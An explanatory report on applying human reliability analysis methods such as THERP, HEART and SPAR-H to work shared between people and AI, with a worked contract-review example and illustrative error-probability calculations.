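# Applying human reliability analysis to work shared between people and AI

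## What human reliability analysis is

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for predicting how, and how often, people will fail at a defined task. An analyst divides the task into steps, gives each step a probability of error, and combines these into a probability that the whole task fails. Engineers and psychologists developed the methods for work in which a single slip can be disastrous, first assembling nuclear weapons and later running reactors and chemical plants. The purpose of HRA is not to assign blame. Boring (2012) explains in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* that analysts attribute an error more to the situation a person works in than to that person's shortcomings.

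HRA is normally part of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates how likely a system is to fail and with what consequences. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, reduces risk to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? A PRA of an oil platform, for example, would combine the failure rates of pumps and valves with the chance, estimated by HRA, that the crew does not shut the platform down in time.

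That figure usually matters a good deal. Boring and Gertman (2016), in *P-203*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, give human error as a root cause of 65 to 85 percent of incidents in commercial nuclear power and 80 to 90 percent in the chemical industry. Such percentages are somewhat suspect because they depend on how far back an investigator traces the causes. Forester, Cooper and colleagues (2009), in *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis in the Context*, report a share of 51 percent for 180 significant nuclear events in 1983 and 1984. They add that the share would rise if it included faulty designs and badly made equipment, which are also people's work.

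### The basic terms

One reactor accident from the training course illustrates the basic terms. The pumps that send water to a reactor's steam generators stop. The reactor should shut itself down, and an emergency water supply should start automatically to carry off the remaining heat. If the emergency supply also fails, the operators have to cool the reactor themselves by opening relief valves to let heat out while other pumps push fresh water in.

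A human failure event is a human action or omission defined by its effect on the system. The analysis estimates the probability of this event, which here is "the operators fail to start the manual cooling". The definition doesn't specify why they fail. They may have misread a gauge, argued for too long or turned the wrong switch, but the reactor overheats in each case. Analysts distinguish errors of omission, such as not opening a valve, from errors of commission, such as shutting off a safety pump too early because the operators think there is too much water.

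The human error probability (HEP) is the expected number of errors on a step divided by the number of opportunities for error. In the course's model, the HEP for failing to start the manual cooling is 0.006, or six failures in a thousand such emergencies. Nobody has observed that many, so estimates like this rely on simulators, similar tasks elsewhere and judgement. Boring puts the usual range of HEPs between 1 in 100,000 and certainty, with skilled actions at roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

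A performance shaping factor is a condition that raises or lowers an error probability, such as time pressure, training or the quality of an interface, including how well a control panel is labelled. Some methods use the term "performance influencing factor" instead. In the same model, the HEP for the manual cooling rises from 0.006 to 0.04 if the reactor has also failed to shut itself down, presumably because the crew then has less time and more to deal with. There is no settled number of factors that an analyst should consider, and methods range from a single one, usually time, to about fifty.

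An event tree is a branching diagram that traces each step's success or failure to an end state. Analysts multiply the probabilities along each path to get the probability of that path. Suppose the emergency water supply fails once in 10,000 demands. If the operators then fail to start the manual cooling, the reactor core is damaged. The probability of both failures is 0.0001 × 0.006, or six in ten million each time the main pumps stop.

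"Error" has a narrower meaning in HRA than in ordinary speech. In *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis*, Swain (1963) counts leaving out a step, doing it wrongly, adding one that does not belong, doing it out of order or doing it too late as errors only if they could make the system less likely to succeed. HRA also excludes sabotage. In *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, Bell and Swain (1983) assume that everyone acts in what they believe to be the plant's best interests, even when they depart from the written procedure.

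### From weapons assembly to reactors and process plants

The approach is older than its name. Alan Swain worked in the reliability department of Sandia Corporation, a contractor in the US nuclear weapons programme. He wrote in a 1963 monograph that Sandia had estimated the effect of human error on a nuclear weapon system about ten years earlier. His colleague L. W. Rook described a version for industrial production at a military symposium in early 1962. In November 1962, Swain presented the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) at a Human Factors Society meeting. Boring considers THERP the first formal HRA method.

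The monograph sets out THERP in five steps. The analyst defines the system failure of interest, lists every human operation that bears on it, predicts an error rate for each, works out the effect of those errors on the system, and recommends changes and recalculates. Swain acknowledged that none of this was new. It was an ordinary reliability study with people in place of hardware, and much of the later argument about HRA has been over whether people can be treated that way.

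Swain's error rates came partly from a data store compiled at the American Institute for Research, which broke an action into what the worker perceives, decides and does. Reading a label of one or two words had a success probability of 0.9999, and reading one of six to eleven words 0.9985. The analyst multiplied all the relevant figures together and subtracted the product from one to get the probability of error. Most of the underlying data came from laboratory experiments. The compilers multiplied the experimental error rates by about 0.008, reasoning that experimenters often design tasks to produce mistakes, so the estimates depended heavily on this one correction. Swain called this kind of prediction "an art as well as a science".

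Through the 1960s Swain and his colleagues collected more data, mainly from weapons assembly. In 1969 he discussed nuclear power with Jens Rasmussen, a researcher at the Risø laboratory in Denmark. The Reactor Safety Study, known by its document number, WASH-1400, provided the opportunity to apply THERP to nuclear power. The US Atomic Energy Commission launched the study in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. More than fifty people worked on it for about three years, and the final report of October 1975 was the first full-scale PRA of nuclear power.

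Human actions had a small part in the Reactor Safety Study. According to Forester and colleagues, the study's analysts found no ready methods and no experts willing to answer their questions about operators, so they supplied probabilities for only a few cases. Still, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) already contains the outline of later HRA. It covers stress, training, written instructions, the "coupling" of one human action to another and the use of a second person as a safeguard. It also states that results accurate to about a factor of ten are adequate for a study of risk.

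A review panel, the Lewis Commission, then criticised the study for its limited data on people, its omission of the possibility that operators might correct problems, and its uncertainty about how people behave in an accident. Six months later, in March 1979, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania misunderstood the state of the reactor during an accident and shut off the water going into it. After that, human error was hard to treat as a side issue. Swain and H. E. Guttmann completed THERP in 1983 with the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which gives analysts methods, models and tables of estimated HEPs. Analysts still commonly call it the THERP handbook. Swain, who said the tables "were not written in stone", was later disappointed that so little new data had come in to revise them.

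The methods spread from nuclear power to chemical processing, offshore oil, air traffic control and spaceflight. In a chemical plant, the task might be isolating a leaking propane condenser, where closing the water valves before the propane valves can burst the condenser. Some users analysed human error less thoroughly than others. Chandler, Chang and colleagues (2006) report in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods Selection Guidance for NASA* that Space Shuttle analysts screened crew and ground errors with THERP and studied them further with a later method, while the International Space Station programme just entered 0.001 for human errors.

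### The main methods

A 2009 review that Boring cites counted 39 methods. These seven come up most often in what follows:

- THERP breaks a task into small actions, takes an error probability for each from the handbook's tables, and combines them in an event tree.
- HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, starts from a short list of generic task types and adjusts for conditions that make error more likely.
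- SPAR-H, the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk method, is a simplified descendant of THERP that uses shaping factors as multipliers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote step-by-step guidance on it for its own risk analysts.
- CREAM, the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method, rates the overall working context, including the workplace and the organisation, and estimates the likelihood of failure from that.
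- ATHEANA, A Technique for Human Event Analysis, is a search for the situations in which a competent crew would probably make a mistake, followed by an estimate of how likely those situations are.
- Phoenix builds its estimates on an explicit model of the causes of error. *A Model-Based Human Reliability Analysis Methodology (Phoenix Method)* presents it as a way to trace dependence between failures to shared causes, and as usable outside nuclear plants.
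- IDHEAS-ECA, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment, is a more recent Nuclear Regulatory Commission method that sorts failures by the mental function that broke down, such as noticing, understanding or deciding.

Methods in the style of THERP are easiest to defend for simple, well-practised actions. Critics trained in the behavioural sciences, whose views Forester and colleagues summarise, object that people, unlike switches that either work or fail, form an understanding of the situation and act on it, and that the worst accidents tend to happen when that understanding is wrong. ATHEANA and CREAM address this objection, but a rich description of context rarely fits into a table, so many of the newer methods rely more on expert judgement for their numbers.

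### The usual order of work

Whatever the method, the work runs in roughly the same order. Bell and Swain give twelve steps for a nuclear plant:

1. Visit the plant and survey the control room.
2. Review, with the engineers who model the system, which human actions matter to it.
3. Have an operator talk or walk through the task until the analyst could nearly perform it.
4. Carry out a task analysis: divide the task into units of behaviour and list the likely errors in each.
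5. Draw the event tree.
6. Assign each error a nominal probability, from tables, other data or judgement.
7. Adjust the probabilities for performance shaping factors.
8. Adjust them again for dependence, the degree to which failure on one step changes the probability of failure on another.
9. Multiply along each path and add up the paths that end in failure.
10. Allow for recovery, the detection and correction of an error before it does harm.
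11. If it seems worthwhile, vary the assumptions to see which ones move the result.
12. Hand the results, with their assumptions, back to the engineers.

In practice, analysts go through this list several times. Recovery comes late because there is no point in studying who might catch an error if it barely affects the system even when nobody does.

The first five steps need no error probabilities, and they are probably where an analysis most easily goes wrong. If nobody lists an error, it gets no probability, and the total comes out too low. Chandler and colleagues therefore rank identifying errors as the most important part of the process. Forester and colleagues warn against doing the job from an office, without talking to people who know the work.

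### Two ways to combine HRA and AI

Two different kinds of research now combine AI and HRA. In one, AI helps carry out the analysis. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems that detect operators' errors as they happen, estimate fatigue or overload from sensors and wearable devices, and assist the analyst with parts of an HRA. The task under study may be entirely traditional, such as running a reactor.

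The other kind applies HRA to work that people do together with AI. An AI system drafts, extracts or checks something, a person relies on it or corrects it, and the analyst estimates how often the finished product will be wrong. The rest of this report covers this kind, not the use of AI as a tool for analysts.

In a conventional PRA, as Boring describes it, engineers usually calculate the failure probability of a mechanical or electronic part from engineering knowledge, and HRA covers the steps where a person acts. Work shared with a language model, the kind of AI system that reads and writes text, does not fit neatly into this division. The model is software, but nobody can work out from its design how often it will misread a clause in a contract. Its mistakes look more like those of a hurried junior colleague than like mechanical failures, but none of HRA's tables describe it.

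### A contract review

The running example is a small pipeline from legal practice. A pipeline is a sequence of steps, some done by people and some by AI, that produces one piece of work. In this example, a client wants to know whether it can leave a supply contract early, and on what terms.

A lawyer frames the question and uploads the contract. A language model extracts the clauses that seem relevant and drafts a summary with quotations. The lawyer checks the draft against the contract and corrects it. A second model then compares each quotation with the original text and flags any that do not match. Finally, a senior lawyer reviews and signs the summary, and it goes to the client.

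This pipeline fails if the client receives a signed summary with an error serious enough to mislead it about its right to leave the contract. The error can start with a person or with a model. The lawyer might ask only about termination for convenience when the client's actual grounds for leaving are the supplier's late deliveries, or she might upload the contract without a later amendment. Even with the right question and all the documents, the model might overlook an exception in a schedule at the back, or state a condition more firmly than the contract does.

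The terms used for the reactor carry over fairly easily. "The lawyer approves a summary that omits the exception" is a human failure event, and her HEP is the share of such summaries she would approve. Plausible performance shaping factors include the length of the contract, the hour of the day and whether the software shows each clause beside its summary. An event tree would branch at every step from framing the question to the signature.

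The checks need more care because they look for different things. Suppose the model has missed the exception but quoted the main clause correctly. The second model flags nothing, since every quotation matches. The lawyer can catch the omission if she reads the schedule herself, but not if she only looks up the clauses the draft cites. The senior lawyer may read the summary more quickly because a colleague and a quotation check have already passed it.

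## Dividing a workflow into steps that can fail

Every error probability in HRA applies to a step, so an analyst has to define the steps before estimating any probabilities. The usual tool is hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a goal into smaller goals until each is small enough to examine for errors. Its inventors wanted to work out what trainees had to learn, and Stanton (2006) writes in *Hierarchical task analysis* that they could not have foreseen how successful it would become.

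### A task analysis of the contract review

The unit of analysis is the operation, which *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (Annett, 2003) defines by its goal, the input that triggers it, the action that attains the goal and the feedback that ends it. When the lawyer checks the model's draft, the goal is a summary that agrees with the contract, the input is the draft, and the action is comparing the draft with the contract and correcting it. The feedback is the weak part, because if she misses an exception in a schedule, the finished summary will look as complete to her as a correct one.

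Broken down this way, the contract review looks roughly like this:

1. The lawyer frames the question.
   - 1.1 Find out why the client wants to leave.
   - 1.2 Collect the contract and its amendments.
   - 1.3 Write the instruction and upload the documents.
2. The first model drafts the summary.
   - 2.1 Find the relevant clauses.
   - 2.2 Summarise them.
   - 2.3 Quote the passages relied on.
3. The lawyer checks the draft.
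   - 3.1 Compare each statement with the clause it cites.
   - 3.2 Read the rest of the contract for anything the draft leaves out.
   - 3.3 Make corrections.
4. The second model compares the quotations with the contract.
5. The senior lawyer reviews the summary and signs it.

A plan accompanies the list and gives the order of the steps and the conditions for doing them. Here the plan is to do steps 1 to 5 in order, return to step 3 if the second model flags a quotation, and return to step 1 if the check shows that the lawyer asked the wrong question.

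The technique has no rule for when to stop dividing. The online handbook Usability BoK describes a rule of thumb: multiply the probability of doing a step badly by the severity of the consequences, and divide further only where the product is large. For HRA, *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Boring, 2014) recommends dividing down to the level at which the analyst can see concrete opportunities for error. Uploading a file doesn't need to be divided into mouse clicks, but checking the draft needs separate entries for 3.1 and 3.2, because a lawyer can do the first perfectly and skip the second.

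Adding AI to a task tends to increase the number of steps. Human Reliability's article *AI Agents and Human Performance*, by the consultant Dominic Furniss, starts with a three-step task in which an operator checks a reading and adjusts a valve, and a supervisor approves the change. When an AI system monitors the reading and makes the adjustment, the task has seven steps. People still do four of them, which consist of reviewing, confirming, monitoring and approving.

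### Coding the errors

The analyst then lists what could go wrong at each step. Boring suggests using the checklist from SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach. It has codes for errors in acting, checking, retrieving information, communicating and selecting, such as "check omitted" or "right check on wrong object". Most of these are types of omission or commission. The table applies these two basic categories to the contract review.

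| Step | Omission | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer frames the question | Leaves out a later amendment | Asks about the wrong ground for leaving |
| First model drafts | Misses the exception in a schedule | Invents a clause, or states a condition too firmly |
| Lawyer checks | Does not read the schedules | "Corrects" a statement that was right |
| Second model compares quotations | Skips a quotation | Flags a quotation that matches |
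| Senior lawyer signs | Signs without reading | Rewords a sentence so that it misleads |

SHERPA has no explicit codes for bad decisions, so Boring adds four. One of them, a correct decision based on wrong or missing information, fits AI-assisted work particularly well. A lawyer who reasons soundly from a draft that lacks the exception makes this error, and checking her reasoning alone would not reveal it.

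The distinction between omission and commission is less clear than the table suggests. A lawyer who approves a misleading summary without reading the schedule has made both kinds of error, the omission by not reading and the commission by approving. In *Human Reliability Analysis*, a critical review of the field, Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues (2009) call the dichotomy simplistic because it ignores research findings on stress, emotion, groups and organisations. The label hardly affects the arithmetic, provided the analyst counts the event only once.

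The way a workflow is divided matters especially for finding errors. Boring and Joe (2014), in *Task Decomposition in Human Reliability Analysis*, describe how nuclear analysts usually work "top-down": they begin with equipment that could fail, find the procedure for operating it, and ask which of its steps someone could get wrong. This finds omissions fairly well but is much worse at finding actions that appear in no procedure. Working "bottom-up" from a task analysis is more likely to catch those, and it can be used for a legal summary, where there is no equipment to start from.

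A bottom-up list eventually needs grouping. Boring treats all the actions tied to one equipment failure as a single human failure event. Here, the analyst would instead group the actions that lead to one misleading statement. Steps 3.1 to 3.3 then become the event "the lawyer approves a summary that omits the exception".

The list of steps can also start too late. Boring and Joe cite a review of reactor incidents involving 270 human errors. Latent errors, made earlier in design or maintenance or by leaving a known problem alone, were four times as common as errors with an immediate effect. Suppose someone at the law firm wrote a standard instruction last spring that tells the model to summarise the numbered clauses, but forgot to mention schedules. That mistake affects every contract the firm has reviewed since. A task analysis that begins with the client's request would not include it.

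### The failure events that AI adds

Most of the errors above could happen in an office with no AI in it. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Nuclear AI Wiki*, identifies some that could not. He works at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, and the wiki condenses six reports he wrote on AI agents in nuclear plants. Its page *Human Reliability Analysis* lists three new human failure events:

- **Following a wrong output.** The operator acts on an incorrect recommendation. In the contract review, the lawyer approves the draft that omits the exception.
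- **Overriding a right output.** The operator rejects correct advice. The lawyer deletes an accurate sentence about the notice period because she remembers a different one from another contract.
- **Accepting fabricated content as fact.** The operator takes something the model made up for information. The lawyer relies on a clause that is not in the contract.

The third event is a special case of the first, so an analyst who adds the probabilities of all three would count some failures twice. Keeping it separate is still useful because different checks catch it. The second model's comparison of quotations would expose an invented clause, but not the missing exception.

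Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, from the same institute, doubts that AI adds failure modes beyond those of earlier automation, arguing that what matters is the person's role towards the technology, not how engineers built it. That seems right for the first two events, which have older names. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) notes that the automation researchers Parasuraman and Riley called relying on unreliable automation "misuse" and neglecting reliable automation "disuse". Fabrication is harder to fit into the older scheme, because a broken sensor also gives false information but doesn't write a plausible clause in the style of the surrounding contract.

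"Following a wrong output" also needs a precise definition. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking requests for court rulings against defendants who had not responded. It counted over-reliance only where assisted reviewers accepted a wrong recommendation on a requirement that unassisted reviewers got right. This is a sensible measure of harm caused by the AI, but it is too narrow for estimating how often the client receives a misleading summary, because the client is misled even if the lawyer would have made the same mistake alone. An analyst needs a count of all the wrong outputs that lawyers accept to estimate the total risk, and the narrower count to decide whether to use the AI at all.

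### New branches in the event tree

Hildebrandt's page *PSA Integration* replaces the usual success-or-failure branch for a human action with two questions: whether the AI's recommendation is correct, and whether the operator follows it. The answers give four paths, which the table shows for 1,000 contract reviews, using invented numbers.

| Path | Reviews | Misleading summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Draft right, lawyer follows it | 882 | 0 |
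| Draft right, lawyer overrides it | 18 | 9 |
| Draft wrong, lawyer follows it | 30 | 30 |
| Draft wrong, lawyer overrides it | 70 | 7 |

Hildebrandt counts the last path as a success, assuming that a person who rejects wrong advice then does the right thing. This is too generous, because a lawyer may see that the notice period is wrong and replace it with another wrong one, as happened in the seven failures in the last row. The second row needs similar care, since some unnecessary changes are harmless.

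The same calculation can be written as a formula. Let *e* be the probability that the draft is wrong, *f* the probability that the lawyer follows a wrong draft, and *r* the probability that her replacement for a wrong draft is also wrong. Let *o* be the probability that she overrides a right draft and *h* the probability that doing so misleads the client. Then the probability of failure at this point is

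*ef* + *e*(1 − *f*)*r* + (1 − *e*)*oh*.

With *e* = 0.1, *f* = 0.3, *r* = 0.1, *o* = 0.02 and *h* = 0.5, the result is 0.046, or 46 misleading summaries in 1,000.

The tree branches on whether the draft is right, which the lawyer doesn't know when she reads it. The analyst needs one probability that she follows a right draft and another that she follows a wrong one. A single figure such as "lawyers accept 91 percent of drafts" gives neither. The analyst also has to decide what counts as one output. If a draft contains twenty statements and the lawyer accepts eighteen and changes two, it makes more sense to draw the branches for each statement, much as the default-judgment study counted each requirement separately.

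The fifth report in Hildebrandt's series tries three existing methods, SPAR-H, IDHEAS-ECA and ATHEANA, on AI-assisted reactor operation. According to the wiki's summary, *Report 5*, none of them can model the interaction between operator and AI without modification. IDHEAS-ECA comes closest because it already treats teamwork as a mental function that can fail. A companion page, *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations*, recommends using all three in turn: ATHEANA to find the dangerous scenarios, IDHEAS-ECA to work out how the failure happens and SPAR-H to estimate its probability. Hildebrandt says his numbers are illustrations. As of April 2026, there were no data on how often operators err when a language model advises them in a nuclear plant.

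### An air crash divided into steps

*Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents* (Jafarli and Al-Douri, 2026) uses the Phoenix method to break down an accident involving both people and automation. The accident was the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, on 10 March 2019.

The plane had a sensor on each side to measure the angle at which it met the oncoming air. Shortly after take-off, the left one failed and read 74.5 degrees, while the right one never went above 15.3. MCAS, software that pushes the nose down when the measured angle is too steep, used only the left sensor, so it activated. After it activated a second time, the pilots cut the electrical power it needed. But they had left the automatic throttle on, and the plane was by then flying so fast that air pressure kept them from raising the nose with the manual trim wheel. They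 switched the power back on to adjust the trim electrically. MCAS activated again and put the plane into a descent they could not stop.

Jafarli and Al-Douri turned the pilots' checklist for this kind of emergency into a tree with five branch points, one for each task: hold the control column, disengage the autopilot, disengage the automatic throttle, switch off the power and trim by hand. Under each branch point they drew a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. Phoenix has a standard list of 19 ways a crew can fail, called failure modes, grouped into gathering information, deciding and acting. Jafarli and Al-Douri also used "no action taken", which another researcher, Levine, had proposed adding to the list. They identified 8 human failure events, caused by 13 occurrences of 7 failure modes. Nine of the 13 were failures in acting, three in deciding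 and one in gathering information.

They then estimated the probability of failure. The base probability of operating the control column incorrectly while holding it is 0.00029, and high stress and degraded attention raise this to 0.0008. By their estimates, trimming by hand was the task most likely to fail, while holding the column and switching off the power, which the crew managed, were the least likely. The estimates match what happened, but this is weak evidence for the method because the authors knew how the flight had ended when they judged the conditions.

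All five branch points are things the crew had to do. MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down, has no branch, although Jafarli and Al-Douri present the case as one of people working with AI. (MCAS was a fixed control rule, not a system that had learned from data.) They acknowledge the gap and write that future work should define failure modes for AI systems, so that analysts can find the causes of AI errors and estimate how often those errors occur.

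Researchers who test language models have started making such lists, though not for HRA. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) sorts mistakes in data analysis by the stage at which they occur: misreading the task, choosing the wrong variables, using the wrong method, misdescribing a relationship or drawing an unsupported conclusion. It counts only the first error in each analysis, which would suit an event tree because later errors often follow from the first. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) names failures of models that gather information over many steps. Three of them apply easily to the contract review. In "observation neglect", the model retrieves the schedule but doesn't use it. In "contradiction neglect", it fails to detect that an amendment conflicts with the main text. In "goal drifting", it loses track of the client's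 question as it gathers more material.

### When the steps are not fixed in advance

Much professional work has no fixed sequence of steps like a pilot's checklist, although we have so far treated the contract review as if it did. A lawyer halfway through the termination clauses may realise that her client would do better to renegotiate the price, and start again with a different question. A model that chooses its own next action may search the correspondence for one contract and not for another. There is also no single sequence to draw in the settings that *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications* (Hildebrandt, 2026) considers, where several AI agents and several people work at the same time in shared communication channels while the plant keeps changing.

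However, a task model can include steps that are optional, can come in any order or can run in parallel. *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior* (Bolton, Zheng and Kang, 2021) adds error probabilities based on CREAM to such models, then uses software to explore the possible paths and compute how likely each outcome is. The errors include starting a step that should not have started, ending one too soon and repeating one needlessly. This answers the objection about order, but analysts must still name every possible step beforehand, which is manageable for the paper's example, a cash machine, and much less so for legal research.

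There is also some evidence that using language models makes work more step-like. *Configuration Work* (2025), a study of professionals who use these models, calls this "discretization". It describes a lawyer who had thought of a piece of work as one smooth action, but found it too unwieldy for the model and had to break it into smaller parts. This gives an analyst ready-made boundaries between steps, but it may also cause errors. Another participant complained that the model responds to separate prompts and tasks, while the work required continuity. If connecting clause 3 of a contract with a schedule forty pages later depends on reading the contract in one go, dividing the reading between prompts can break the connection.

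*Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey of ways to improve models' answers by having them do more work on each question, states that steps laid down by human designers suit tasks with known processes and a clear flow, perhaps built up over years of experience. HRA probably suits the same tasks. A firm that reviews hundreds of supply contracts in the same way can apply HRA to that review. When an agent chooses its own steps in a one-off investigation, an analyst can classify the errors in the record afterwards, but that is closer to investigating an accident than to predicting one.

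### How finely to divide

Even where everyone agrees on what the work consists of, two analysts can divide it differently and get different answers. Suppose the lawyer's check of the draft has an error probability of 0.01. An analyst decides that this is too coarse and splits it into ten steps, one for each section of the contract, but gives each of them the original 0.01. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the check, the probability of failure is now

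1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096.

The check's calculated error probability is now almost ten times higher, even though the office does the work in the same way. To keep the total unchanged, each of the ten steps would need an error probability of about 0.001.

Splitting can also make the work look too safe. If the analyst models the ten parts as ten chances to catch the same error, all of which must fail before harm results, the calculated probability is 0.01 to the tenth power, which is absurdly small. Boring notes more generally that treating ungrouped steps as separate events raises the total probability when any one failure is enough to cause harm and lowers it when all the steps must fail.

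A problem similar to the second one appeared in the Ispra study, a 1980s benchmark exercise in which several teams analysed the same tasks. As Boring and Joe recount, the teams first identified different failure events, so their results were hard to compare. The organisers then defined the event for everyone, but the teams still modelled it differently. Some of those that divided it more finely got error probabilities that the study's authors considered unrealistically low, because those teams had not properly allowed for one failure making another more likely. In the third round, all the teams had to use the same steps and event tree, and most of the disagreement went away.

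The practical remedy is to decide how finely to divide the workflow before choosing any numbers, and to use error rates measured at that level. For AI steps, this means checking, for example, whether test results are reported per clause or per contract, because misreading 1 percent of clauses is very different from getting 1 percent of contracts wrong. This makes analyses consistent with one another, but it doesn't show which level is right.

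Dividing the work itself, and not just the analysis of it, can change how likely errors are, since smaller tasks may be easier. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that cuts a task into the smallest possible pieces, corrects errors at each one and discards answers whose form suggests an error. According to the paper, this creates many more points at which the work can fail. Even one error in 10,000 steps would mean about a hundred errors in a million, but MAKER made none. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the correct next move is always well defined, which is rarely true of work on contracts. Still, the result shows that an error probability measured on a large step is a poor guide to the error probabilities of the small steps that could replace it.

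### Harm without a failed step

Suppose the lawyer uploads the complete contract on Monday and the model summarises it correctly. She checks the summary properly, and the quotations match. On Wednesday the client's purchasing department agrees a new notice period with the supplier and assumes the lawyers will hear about it. The senior lawyer signs on Thursday. The client gets a misleading summary even though everyone did their own step as instructed.

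Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for cases like this. It treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst names the losses to avoid and draws a diagram of who or what controls what, showing the instructions sent and the feedback returned. For each instruction, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if it is missing, given when it should not be, given too early, too late or out of order, or stopped too soon or continued too long. Finally, the analyst looks for causes, which often include a controller's outdated picture of what it controls. In the contract review, the senior lawyer controls what the client hears, but she gets no feedback that the contract has changed.

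Flight 302 partly supports Leveson's view. The sensor did break, but MCAS behaved as its designers intended, given the reading it received. Adhikari and colleagues make a related point about supposedly independent barriers. At the Sellafield nuclear site, people saw signs of a leak but put off investigating because they trusted the other layers of protection. Adhikari and colleagues argue more generally that a system can fail through reasonable behaviour by everyone involved.

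The objection is that a list of existing steps doesn't help an analyst think of a missing one. In the contract example, the missing step is "confirm on the day of signing that nothing has changed". A defender of HRA could reply that leaving it out is an ordinary omission, which is true once someone has thought of the step.

Analysts can borrow the remedy and keep the rest of the method. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) attaches failure modes to each exchange between person and machine as well as to the parties themselves. In one of its examples, a system recommends a new landing sequence for aircraft. The operator may not understand the recommendation in time to benefit from it, or may use it without understanding it. A 2026 report for ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, likewise recommends considering the whole system before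 concentrating on the AI component. STPA gives no probabilities, so it can't be used to estimate how often the client will be misled. It is better used before HRA, to find events that a list of steps would miss.

### What people do that no step records

Erik Hollnagel, the psychologist who developed CREAM, later criticised the habit of studying safety by counting failures, which he calls Safety-I. In his alternative, Safety-II, safety is the ability to succeed when conditions vary, and people provide much of it by adjusting what they do. The same adjustments usually make things go right and occasionally make them go wrong, so an analyst who looks only at errors misses the cases where they helped.

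While studying how automation might fit into intensive care, Furniss and a colleague found that experienced nurses sometimes gave a drug without a prescription when the need was urgent and no doctor was available, although hospital rules forbade it. The nurses judged that waiting could be more dangerous than giving a fairly safe drug, particularly one the patient was already receiving. An AI prescribing system built on the official rules would have blocked them.

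This criticism applies less to HRA than it may seem. Swain's 1963 definition counts a departure from the rules as an error only if it could make the system less likely to succeed, so the nurses' practice is not necessarily an error. Bell and Swain's procedure also has the analyst walk through the task with someone who does it. But the nurses in Furniss's case did not want management to know about the practice because they expected managers to stop it, so they might well have shown an outsider the official version of the task instead.

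The problem is especially difficult when AI takes over a step. A lawyer who reads a whole contract to find the termination clause may notice that the insurance clause has expired and call the client about it. A task analysis of "find the termination clause" would not include that call. If a model finds the clause more reliably than she does, the step's error probability falls and the analysis shows an improvement, but the event tree leaves out the fact that the client no longer gets the call about the insurance.

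## Estimating the error probability of the human steps

Once the steps are listed, each human step needs a human error probability (HEP). Methods differ in how many standard values they offer and how they combine the performance shaping factors, so they can give the same step quite different HEPs.

The step here is the lawyer's check in the contract review. The first model's draft omits the exception in the schedule, and the HEP is the probability that she approves the draft anyway (*f* in the event tree formula). She is experienced, but she has only an hour before the summary is due to the senior lawyer, and the check usually takes her forty minutes. Nothing in the draft suggests that anything is missing. The starting values and multipliers below come from the methods, but the judgements about which of them fit the lawyer are illustrative.

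### HEART

HEART, which J. C. Williams introduced in the 1980s, is probably the quickest of the three methods. Each of its generic tasks has a typical error probability, and each error-producing condition, HEART's version of a performance shaping factor, has a maximum multiplier. The analyst picks the closest task, judges what proportion of each condition's full effect is present, from 0 to 1, and calculates

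HEP = generic value × [(multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1] × …,

with one bracket for each condition.

The lawyer's check could count as a "complex task requiring high level of comprehension and skill", with a generic value of 0.16. A shortage of time for finding and correcting errors has a maximum multiplier of 11. She is hurried but not desperate, so the analyst sets the proportion at 0.1, and the bracket comes to (11 − 1) × 0.1 + 1 = 2. Poor feedback has a maximum multiplier of 4, and a proportion of 0.2 gives 1.6. The HEP is

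0.16 × 2 × 1.6 ≈ 0.51.

Another analyst might regard checking supply contracts as routine, highly practised work, for which the generic value is 0.02. The HEP is then 0.064, an eighth of the first analyst's estimate for the same lawyer and contract. The choice of proportions also affects the result. If the first analyst raises the proportion for time from 0.1 to 0.3, the formula gives 1.02, which the analyst has to cap at 1 because a probability can't be higher.

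### SPAR-H

SPAR-H starts from an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis, which means working out what is happening and what to do about it, or 0.001 for action, which means carrying out a known procedure. It then applies a multiplier for each of eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, explain that the multipliers typically represent normal, degraded and severely degraded performance, and that some factors can also lower the probability. Most of the multipliers can be traced to THERP.

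Noticing that a summary lacks something is diagnosis, so the lawyer's check starts at an HEP of 0.01. She has more time than she usually needs, so available time keeps its normal multiplier of 1, but her hurry counts as high stress, which has a multiplier of 2. The contract is moderately complex, which also has a multiplier of 2. The ergonomics are poor because the software doesn't show which parts of the contract the draft leaves out, so their multiplier is 10. Together the multipliers come to 40, which gives a simple HEP of 0.4.

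SPAR-H corrects this figure when three or more factors are negative, as they are here. If *N* is the starting value and *M* the product of the multipliers, the corrected value is

HEP = *NM* / [*N*(*M* − 1) + 1] = 0.4 / 1.39 ≈ 0.29.

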